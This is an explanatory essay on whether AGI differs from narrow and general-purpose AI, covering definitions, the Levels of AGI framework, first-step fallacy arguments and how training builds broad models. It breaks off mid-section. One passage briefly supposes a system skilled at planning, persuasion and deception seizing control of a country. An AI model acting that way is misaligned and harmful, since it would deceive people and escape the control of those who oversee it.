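# Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI: whether general intelligence is a separate step, and what that means for forecasting its risks

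## What narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in breadth (how many kinds of task they can do) and level (how well they do them compared with people). Developers build or train a narrow AI system for one task or a small family of tasks, and must rebuild or retrain it for others. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without being retrained for each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) most commonly means a system that matches people across roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have long disputed whether developing the methods behind general-purpose models further will lead to AGI, or whether AGI requires a separate advance. The answer matters for safety because some writers expect the gravest dangers of AI only after AGI exists.

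The chess engine Stockfish is a clear case of narrow AI. It plays chess better than any human and does nothing else. To make it play draughts, a programmer would have to supply new rules of movement and a new way of scoring positions.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general-purpose model. It uses the same weights (the numbers set during training) to summarise a contract, write a program and translate a letter. The user describes the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model learns it from the prompt with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

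Nobody has yet built a system that could learn any office job. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) quotes a proposal by Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. Such a system might start in an accounts department knowing less than Astra. Its colleagues would teach it payroll, then purchasing, and a month later it would still know how to do payroll. This lasting improvement from experience, without loss of earlier knowledge, is called continual learning.

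### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human intelligence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that this definition ties AGI to brain-like processes as well as to abilities. The objection seems too strict, because Gubrud immediately added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, and that what mattered was whether they could replace people at running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

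His phrase did not spread, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently. Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted something less provocative than their working title, "Real AI". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001. Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* puts it at "2002 or so".

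The editors avoided the existing phrase "strong AI" because philosophers already used it for John Searle's question of whether a suitably programmed computer has a mind, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of programs like the chess computer Deep Blue. "AGI" also recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from IQ tests. Its opposite became "narrow AI", which Goertzel describes as systems that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure if the context or goal changes even a little. The contrast identified generality as what chess programs lacked, but didn't specify how much generality would be enough, or at what level of skill.

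### Four families of definition

AGI still has no agreed definition. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable. Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI believes AGI may have arrived or become imminent with Astra. Musser adds that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Most of the disagreement comes from four types of definition.

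OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues like that this definition doesn't depend on how a system works internally, but they see two weaknesses. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear economic value. Also, a system normally has to be deployed to produce economic value, so a law or a union agreement could keep a fully capable system from qualifying as AGI.

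In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test scores. They divide cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, vision and speed, and give each 10% of the total score. AGI requires 100%, so a system that was perfect in nine areas but could not store new memories would score 90% and not qualify. The definition, which they say describes "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", leaves out physical skill and specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100% and still be bad at tax law.

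Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten faculties, though their list is somewhat different. They would report results for each faculty rather than a single total. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would test the whole system, including its harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. They concede the awkward result that the same model's measured intelligence can rise or fall when its harness changes.

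François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking account of what its designers built in, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. On this view, skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce almost any level of it with enough training data. A system would meet Chollet's standard if it mastered unfamiliar tasks after about as much practice as a person needs. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, applies a similar standard when he says that a truly intelligent system should not need to learn from the whole Internet.

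The last family drops the human yardstick altogether. Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled down some 70 published definitions to one sentence, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version is a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), taken over all computable environments μ

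Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, especially simple ones. The measure scores agents but sets no threshold for AGI. It can't be computed exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Goertzel notes that workable approximations exist and that humans score far below the maximum.

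The same system can meet one of these definitions and fall short of another. Nilsson's trainee fails the charter's test on its first morning because it does no job better than the staff, yet it might do very well on Chollet's. If developers trained a model at vast expense on records of every existing occupation, it could pass the charter's test and still do badly on Chollet's.

### The grid of performance against generality

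Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, because they could do many things that nobody had trained them to do. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied that breadth must come with a measure of performance, because a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet general in a useful sense. Their framework therefore grades performance and generality separately.

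| Level | Performance standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
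| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The examples come from the framework and date from 2023 and 2024. The fifth version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renames Level 4 "Exceptional". A general system earns a level by reaching that standard on most cognitive tasks, so it may be far better at some of them. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was at the Emerging level on most other tasks, so its overall grade was Emerging. The general column also includes learning new skills. Autonomy, meaning how much people leave a system to act alone, has a separate scale.

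The percentiles are harder to reach than they seem, because above Level 1 each task compares the system with adults who already have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means only people who are literate and fluent in English. Very few people would match the median practising translator, programmer and accountant in all three fields. Depending on which tasks count, "Competent AGI" could therefore require more breadth than any individual has, while Hendrycks and colleagues require only the range of one educated adult. Morris and colleagues leave the list of tasks open and don't specify what share a system must pass, though they expect it to be a very high percentage short of 100.

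In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the grid's two columns with five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) traces this change to their complaint that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. The complaint is fair, since the grid puts AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, alongside Stockfish, which plays only chess. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework behind the grid with making generality an explicit axis, but points out that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the tests, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them.

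Still, a scale of levels fits the way some developers now talk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", a remark that appears in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

### The legal definition of a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines general-purpose AI models without reference to human-level performance. Such a model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider markets it, and can form part of many different downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market. The Act sets no percentile or human comparison group for "competently". As a rough guide, one of its recitals says that a model should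 count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts). Even for the stricter tier, which covers models with "systemic risk", the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models rather than with people's.

European legislators regulated models for their breadth of ability without waiting for human-level AI, so a provider can have duties under the Act for a model that nobody would call AGI.

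### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Someone who calls AGI a distinct prerequisite may be making any of three claims, and they need separate names.

The property claim is that generality is something other than skill at many tasks. If it is true, two systems could do equally well on every existing test even though one had general intelligence and the other only a large stock of skills. Dhar and colleagues reject this claim. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, E[f(t)], where f(t) is its score between 0 and 1 on task t. The rival view, which they call realism, adds a hidden trait that produces the scores. In their thought experiment, one engineer trains a robot across handball, badminton and polo and succeeds, while another looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails. But they assume both outcomes, so the example shows only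 that an engineer can pursue breadth without believing in a hidden trait, not that no such trait exists.

The research claim is that reaching AGI needs advances that work on narrow systems does not produce. Goertzel's version, the "core AGI hypothesis", holds that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building systems with narrower scope and weaker generalisation. He reports that most of the older AGI research community assumed some form of this, while many who came to the subject through the success of deep neural networks expect step-by-step improvement to be enough.

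The danger claim is that certain harms cannot occur before AGI exists. Morris and colleagues note that some people use the concept of AGI to mark the point where extreme risks begin. Their own, milder view is that worries about existential risk are most likely to materialise at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels of general AI, and that below Expert AGI the risks come more from what people do with the systems.

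General intelligence could be a separate property without needing separate research or bringing separate dangers. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a specific task, like playing chess, but that mastering it opens up a much broader capacity. If he is right, training for one task can produce a general ability as a by-product, without separate research. Someone could also deny that the dangers are separate, on the ground that a narrow program for designing toxins is dangerous enough by itself.

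A person can also accept the research claim without the others. An engineer might think that generality is just a long list of skills and that one of them, continual learning, needs a method nobody has invented yet, and still fear what criminals could do with today's models.

Or suppose that generality is only breadth of skill and that ordinary training will eventually supply all of it. Seizing control of a country might still require one system to be highly skilled at planning, persuasion, engineering and deception at the same time. The danger claim would then hold for that harm, even though AGI would involve no special property, require no new research and could arrive soon.

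## The argument that progress on narrow tasks does not lead to general intelligence

The research claim, that AGI needs advances which work on narrow systems does not produce, is older than the term AGI and grew out of early work on machine translation. When the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the field's first conference in 1952, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time, and one group at Georgetown University claimed that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian was close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that early success had misled researchers. They had solved many problems, he wrote, but these were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

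Bar-Hillel considered a program translating a twenty-word Russian sentence into English. Most of the words have several possible English equivalents, so the sentence starts with tens of thousands of possible renderings. If the program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 renderings remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Bar-Hillel thought that most of the work would still lie ahead. He borrowed the term "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of a problem needs only a quarter of the effort already spent on the rest. He expected it to need many times that effort, and he thought a few percent would never be solved.

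The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades, extended this argument to the whole field. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits Bar-Hillel with the phrase "first-step fallacy". Someone who calls a program a first step assumes that a last step exists and lies on the same path. But a person who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by climbing further. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers' claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

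Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the monkey analogy and lists the first-step fallacy first among four mistakes that she thinks explain AI's repeated cycles of overconfidence and disappointment. Her examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, all of which people had hailed as steps towards something much larger. She discusses the fallacy in only a few paragraphs, and most of her evidence for it comes elsewhere in the paper. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, make the point more cautiously. They write that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from the kind people use in everyday life, and that advances in one may not apply to the other.

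In full, the argument has five steps:

1. A system can become very good at one task by means that are useless for other tasks.
2. AI's best-known successes came about in this way.
3. General intelligence requires coping with unfamiliar situations, and for that a system needs something those successes did not require, usually called common sense.
4. So those successes are not evidence that general intelligence is getting closer.
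5. More work of the same kind will not lead to it either.

Step 4 is about evidence, but step 5 is a prediction about research, so it needs a further reason. A climber who has no evidence that a path leads to the summit can't conclude that it stops short. Dreyfus goes further and sees no reason to think that AI is even possible.

### Why skill at one task is weak evidence

The clearest support for step 1 is Chollet's view that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence. Either built-in knowledge or training data can produce skill at a fixed task.

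Noughts and crosses, for instance, has 5,478 legal positions. A programmer can store the best move for every unfinished one, and the resulting program will never lose. If someone adds a fourth row and column to the board, the program has no stored move to play. Training data can serve the same purpose as the stored moves. A system that has seen examples of nearly every situation in a task can do well by finding the closest one and copying its answer.

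The argument depends on the task being fixed. A developer who knows what a test will contain can prepare a system for it, but can't store answers to questions that nobody has thought of. Skill therefore becomes better evidence of general intelligence as the tasks become more varied and harder to predict. Chollet's point is a reason to reject a chess score as a measure of general intelligence, but not to reject all test scores.

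A system can also acquire misleading skill without its developers intending it. Mitchell describes "shortcut learning", in which a neural network picks up statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a test might ask whether one sentence follows from another. If the sentences usually share most of their words when the answer is yes, a network can score well by checking for shared words. It will then wrongly answer yes when asked whether "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor". Small, specially designed changes to an input, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can also make such networks fail.

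She adds that researchers make the problem worse when they name tests after the ability they hope to measure. By 2021 the best systems had scored higher than humans on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and headlines said that computers were better than people at reading. The human scores typically came from paid online workers, and the tests covered only limited versions of the abilities they were named after.

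This evidence supports step 1 well because it shows that a system can score highly using narrow methods, but it can't show that every high score depends on a shortcut. Mitchell herself reports that researchers disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would fix the weakness or something more basic was missing.

Some researchers doubt that the line between skill and intelligence is as sharp as step 1 suggests. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do", which would exclude the noughts-and-crosses program. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, was more willing to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent. He had studied competitive Rubik's cube solvers, who learn many specific rules from one another and practise them until they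 are automatic. Much human expertise seems to be like this. But a cube solver can also learn to drive, so Krakauer's example does not settle the question of generality.

### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and GPT-3

How well step 2 describes a system depends on what its developers supplied, what the system learned, and what the developers would have to redo for a new task.

IBM's engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, a library of openings prepared with grandmasters' help, tables of solved endgames, and a formula that scored positions on about 8,000 features, such as king safety. The machine examined roughly 200 million positions a second and chose the line with the best score. It learned almost nothing itself, although the engineers tuned part of the formula automatically. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

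Deep Blue is a very good example of the first-step fallacy. To make it play Go, the engineers would have needed a new formula and new openings. They would also have needed new chips, because they had built much of the chess knowledge into the hardware. Even then they would probably have failed, because a typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a formula that scored Go positions well.

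DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with much less. Its developers supplied the rules, a way to represent the board and moves as numbers, a neural network design, and a procedure for searching ahead. The network began with random settings and learned from games AlphaZero played against itself. In each position, the network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. The search explored those suggestions and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the result of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which then produced better examples for training.

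AlphaZero played some 44 million games to learn chess. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. So although AlphaZero plays well, it does poorly by Chollet's standard of learning from little experience.

To move from chess to shogi or Go, DeepMind kept the learning procedure and nearly all of its settings. It supplied the new rules and a new representation of the board, then trained a new network from random play, without using what the chess network had learned. The name AlphaZero therefore covers three separately trained, narrow players and one fairly general method for producing them. The method was built for two-player games in which both sides see the whole board, so it would need substantial changes for poker.

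AlphaZero only partly fits step 2. Its skill at chess did not carry over to other games, but its training method did. Winning at chess was therefore some evidence that the method would work on another board game, though not that the same network could play Go. People who argue about whether narrow progress "transfers" often don't say whether they mean the skill or the method.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, having trained it to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. A user could type a few English words with their French equivalents, followed by another English word, and GPT-3 would supply the French. Researchers call this few-shot learning, a form of in-context learning. For many language tasks, nobody had to write a new formula or train a new network.

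In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) describes the change as a shift between two approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology for which engineers still have to design each application. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can handle new tasks with little or no specific training because it draws on what it learned from others. He treats these approaches as ends of a spectrum, since people can divide up tasks in many ways. For example, AlphaZero trained only against itself and then faced opponents with other styles of play, which could count as the same task or a new one.

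Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well wherever data is plentiful, and thinks it might even automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. But he thinks it would fail at jobs such as running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors, governments, and how all of these will change. Developers can't simulate all this repeatedly, and there are too few chief executives to supply the billions of training steps that a game-playing system may use. Ngo expects the first systems that can do such jobs to learn broad skills on other tasks and reuse them. Human chief executives already do this, since neither evolution nor childhood gave them much practice at running a company.

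In a comment on Mitchell's paper, Ngo grants that people underestimate the gap between games with almost unlimited data and tasks with very little. But he thinks it is misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning. He seems to be right that GPT-3 does not belong in a list with Deep Blue. IBM's engineers would have had to redo much of their work to adapt Deep Blue to each new task, and GPT-3 removed a large part of that kind of work.

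Few-shot learning does not establish that GPT-3 had general intelligence, or that larger versions would acquire it. A form of Chollet's worry about training data still applies, because a task that is new to the developers may not be new to a model trained on a large part of the Internet. To avoid this problem, Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be unfamiliar to whoever takes the test. Few-shot learning gives a reason to reject step 2 for language models, but it does not show how far they can generalise.

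In discussing another fallacy, Mitchell points out that chess is hard for people and fairly easy for computers, whereas everyday perception is the reverse, so success at chess is weak evidence about the rest of intelligence. Ngo replies that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for computers, mathematics and physics might be too. The parallel isn't exact, since chess has a fixed board and a finite set of positions, while mathematicians can always pose new kinds of problem. But his reply identifies a weakness in the argument, which is that people may be wrong about which tasks need general intelligence. If they are, a system could do a great deal of important work without it.

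### Whether there is a general intelligence to reach

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, thinks people have no general intelligence for a machine to match. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called the generality of human thought "simply an illusion" on a podcast. As one example, he said people are terrible at chess compared with computers because they lack the speed and memory to look ahead through many lines of play.

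Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it is learning. He calls a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can do this, and he considers both brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

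The limit that Hassabis accepted comes from the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for good solutions by trying one possibility after another. For any two such algorithms, A and B:

Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B), summed over all possible functions f

Here f assigns a value to each possible solution, m is the number of different solutions tried so far, and d is the list of values found. The sets of solutions and values are both finite. Averaged over every possible f, A and B are equally likely to produce any given list of values, so neither does better than the other or than trying solutions at random.

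A similar result holds for prediction, where the reason is easier to see. Suppose a program reads 20 binary digits and has to guess the next one, and every sequence of 21 digits is equally likely. Whatever the first 20 digits are, two sequences begin with them, one ending in 0 and one in 1. Any guess is therefore right half the time. After 01010101010101010101, a program that continues the pattern by guessing 0 does no better on average than one that guesses 1.

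The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible function with equal weight, and almost all of these have no pattern. The problems that people and machines actually face are full of patterns: objects fall, sentences have grammar, and tomorrow's weather resembles today's. Where patterns are more common than they would be by chance, a program that looks for them does better than one that doesn't. The theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions about the world, but not that it needs a different set for each task. Assumptions based on the regularities of the physical world might work for a very large number of tasks.

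Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They are not convinced that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but they argue that it wouldn't matter if it were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people.

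A simple count supports them. A memory of n bits can be in 2^n different states, so it can represent at most 2^n different functions. There are 2^(2^60) functions that assign a yes or no to every combination of 60 binary inputs. A machine that could represent any one of them would need at least 2^60 bits of memory, about 144,000 terabytes, and each additional input would double that.

But this applies to every physical machine, so it can't distinguish human intelligence from any AI that someone might build. Most of the functions in the count are also as patternless as the ones in the theorem, and nobody would want to compute them. The human limits that matter are on useful tasks, such as playing chess as well as a computer or navigating by echo as bats do. LeCun has a point about these limits. They are a reason not to treat human ability as the upper limit for AI, but people can still use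 human breadth as a standard.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of intelligence that cover everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's. The theorem doesn't quite apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives more weight to simpler environments, because under unequal weights some agents can do better than others. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but learning to read takes effort once and then helps with thousands of tasks. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and can hurt when they compete for the network's capacity, though how often each happens has to be determined by experiment.

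They would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They expect the best systems to specialise, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. They would measure this intelligence by how fast a system learns new skills, but they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

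Their definition is closer to AGI than the slogan suggests. A system that could learn to outperform people at any human task would, once it had learned enough of them, match people across roughly the whole range, which is what most people mean by AGI. They don't rule out one system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry, but they expect it to perform worse than specialised systems unless it develops specialised parts, which it might do by sending different inputs to different sections of the network.

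The part of LeCun's challenge that still stands counts against the property claim, the idea that generality is something other than skill at many tasks. If human intelligence is a large collection of specialised abilities plus a good capacity to learn more, there may be no single missing ingredient that separates narrow systems from general ones. But LeCun accepts a version of the research claim. He and his co-authors recommend systems that model how the world works and use the model to plan, and they regard today's language models as a local optimum, a design that small improvements will not turn into the best one.

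### Predicting which research will fail

The history in Mitchell is good reason for the caution in step 4. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies invested in "expert systems", programs built from rules that specialists wrote down about their trade. These programs often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they had not thought to write down. In both cases, success on selected problems had led people to underestimate the remaining ones.

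Pessimists have made the opposite mistake, and Bar-Hillel's forecast is one of the clearest examples. He asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. English speakers see at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the relevant knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He added that even this would not be enough, because people constantly infer facts they have never stored. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine.

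Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators. He had heard of proposals to use machines that learn, but considered them premature at best.

Bar-Hillel looked right for a long time. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested neural translation systems on ambiguous sentences that require common sense, and the systems chose correctly at most 60.1% of the time. But when a blogger put Bar-Hillel's sentence to Anthropic's model Claude in February 2026, Claude answered that the pen was probably a playpen or an animal pen, since a box would not fit inside a writing pen (The Universe of Discourse, *Language models imply world models*, 2026).

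The blogger acknowledges that Claude may have seen this famous example in its training data, so he tried others. Claude interpreted "what suit was the king" as a question about playing cards. When he changed "suit" to "color", it rated a chess piece as more likely. When he added that the sentence came from German, it went back to cards, because German card players call a suit "Farbe", which also means colour. Claude also accepted some readings that the blogger considered ungrammatical. This was one informal conversation and can't establish how reliable Claude is. But Bar-Hillel had ruled out every imaginable program, so even modest evidence weighs considerably against his claim.

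Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, and that the dictionaries and rules of 1960 did not contain it. But he wrongly concluded that no program ever could. The programs he had examined all depended on people to write the knowledge in, and he never showed that a machine could not learn it from text.

LeCun now makes a similar prediction about language models. According to The Decoder, he believes the AI industry is repeating an old error, convinced each time that it has found the way to human-level intelligence. He believes that "tokenizing the world" (breaking it into small units for a network to predict) will not produce such intelligence. Adam Brown of DeepMind disagrees, arguing that simple next-word prediction at a massive scale produces complexity that people perceive as understanding.

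The first-step fallacy is a good reason not to take a model's success on one task, or on several similar ones, as a sign that the remaining tasks will be solved too. But it can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't show whether a method is unable to reach general intelligence or just hasn't reached it yet. To show that a method will fall short, a critic has to name an ability that people have and explain what in the method stops a system from acquiring it. Anyone who studied Deep Blue's design could do this for Go, because the machine could not learn a new game and nobody could write the scoring formula it would have needed. A forecast that language models will stall needs an equally specific explanation.

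## How training on broad data produces general-purpose models

Developers train language models in stages. The first stage gives a model most of its range of abilities, and the later stages make those abilities easier to use or improve the model's skill in chosen areas.

### Next-token prediction

Developers start by splitting a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

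L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), summed over positions t = 1 to T

Here θ is the model's weights, T is the number of tokens, and p_θ is the probability the model assigned to x_t, the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss for a token is 0.69 if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

Nothing in the formula is specific to arithmetic or detective stories, but the training text contains both. A model that can add will do better at predicting what follows "317 + 486 =". One that has kept track of the clues will do better at predicting the name after "the murderer was". Memorising helps only where the same passage comes up again, and there are 810,000 addition problems with two three-digit numbers. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so training favours weights that help with many tasks.

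Training puts little pressure on a model to learn rare tasks. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a model raises its probability for those answers from 10% to nearly 100%, its average loss falls by only about 0.0000023. A model can therefore get through much of its training without learning to multiply, and a large gain in ability can lower the loss only slightly.

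Dhar and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect broad training to help. Learning theory can set a limit on the gap between a model's error on training examples and its error on new ones. They argue that learning n tasks together shrinks this limit by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would cut it to a tenth. The guarantee applies to new tasks only if they come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so it does not cover a task of an entirely different kind.

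### Learning from the prompt and following instructions

The same training also produces in-context learning. Many documents contain glossaries, lists and worked exercises in which the later entries follow the pattern of the early ones. A model that picks up the pattern predicts the later entries better, so training rewards learning from earlier text in the same document. A prompt that contains a few examples resembles the start of such a document, so the model can continue the pattern in the same way.

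When OpenAI tested GPT-3 with examples in the prompt in 2020, the largest version answered essentially every two-digit addition correctly, about 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The smaller versions did much worse. This in-context learning widens the range of tasks a model can do, because users can set tasks that the developers never thought of. But the model doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone.

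A model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Instruction tuning corrects this by continuing training on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same, but usually only the tokens of the response count towards it. Dhar and colleagues mention T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML as models whose developers varied the tasks and their wording so that the models would handle other tasks and wordings. In Google's original FLAN experiment in 2021, researchers grouped more than 60 datasets by type of task, left one type out of the tuning, and then tested the model on it. With no examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

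Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so it probably adds little knowledge. It makes the model more general in practice by letting people use abilities it already had.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The next stage mainly adds skill in particular areas. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In one common method, each attempt i receives an adjustment of

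A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that problem. If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none of them stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the earlier stages to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

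Reinforcement learning sometimes extends what a model can do, but much of its effect is to make existing ability more reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, and compared the model before and after with up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. The model could already find most of the answers before this training, which reduced the number of attempts it needed but also lost it a few solutions. On BoxNet, a puzzle the model had rarely solved before, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

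### Whether training on mathematics helps with other work

Reinforcement learning on mathematics would broaden a model's abilities if the gains carried over to unrelated tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and another by imitating solutions written by a larger model.

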